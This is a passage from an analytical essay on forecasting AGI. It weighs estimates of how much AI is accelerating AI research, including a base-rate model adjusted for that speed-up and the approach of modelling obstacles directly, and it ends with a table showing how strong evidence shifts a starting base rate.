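Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

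Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a range of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

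Cotra's answer depends heavily on METR's factor of two. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give about a threefold increase in research work before the final adjustment. She also thinks the speed-up could feed on itself, and that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. But the argument behind her factor of 10 also gives a reason for doubt, because it assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

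#### More code at Anthropic

A second estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put this figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

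According to a comment on Kwa's note, if coding had taken half of researchers' time and every piece of research still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output and the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that researchers now write more code for each result. The GitHub study found a lot of the second effect.

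#### Other laboratories

Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. OpenAI has measured how often its agents succeed at research tasks, which is different from the speed of progress. Agents could complete many more tasks without making models improve any faster if the tasks they still fail at are the ones that limit progress.

The evidence for a real departure from history is therefore strongest at one company, on one type of task, over about a year. It is enough to show that AI's role in its own development is more than speculation, but how large the effect is and how long it will last are much less certain.

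#### Putting the speed-up into a base-rate model

Base rates can still be used if AI speeds up AI research, because Davidson's version with researcher-years can count work by AI systems as extra research effort. With his central values, the chance of AGI in the next year is about 0.5%. If AI made the whole field's research effort ten times as large, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, the total effort ever spent on AI would roughly double in a year. That year would then contain about 75 trials instead of 10.5, and the chance of AGI would rise to about 3.6%.

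That is a sevenfold increase, but the number is still low because the model doesn't account for how close today's systems are to AGI. A forecaster who thinks they are very close needs a different kind of argument.

### Modelling the obstacles directly

One alternative is to work out what a technology requires and when people could supply it. For example, after the discovery of fission in 1938, physicists could calculate from atomic masses that splitting uranium would release millions of times as much energy per atom as a chemical reaction. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the slow improvement of chemical explosives.

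Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recommends that researchers choose a specific technology that advanced AI might develop, make explicit assumptions about the AI systems working on it, and estimate how long those systems would take or what resources they would need. The essay criticizes arguments from loose analogies for turning into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another.

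Epoch AI's examples of success include Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, which came 41 years before a rocket reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke's description of communications satellites, which came about 19 years before they worked as he proposed. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they succeeded. Both men were right about what was possible but didn't show when it would happen. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the amount of fuel a rocket needs, but no one could have used it to predict that the German army would pay for the V-2.

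To predict a date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast people will overcome each obstacle, usually from history. Bio Anchors modelled the obstacles to AGI directly, but its main error still came from using too short a historical record.

Base rates also allow for obstacles that nobody has thought of. A detailed model includes only the steps its author knows about, but the outcomes of similar projects reflect unexpected problems too, even if those problems weren't recorded.

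How much a base rate should affect the final forecast depends on how strong the other evidence is. A forecaster might start with a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years, using p = 1/300, or 12%, using Laplace's rule, and then learn something that is more likely if AGI is that close.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is within ten years | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|
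| 1 (no information) | 2.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 21% | 58% |
| 100 | 73% | 93% |

The choice of base rate still makes a large difference when the evidence is moderately strong, but very strong evidence leads both forecasters to think AGI is likely. Whether they have judged that evidence correctly then matters much more than their reference class.
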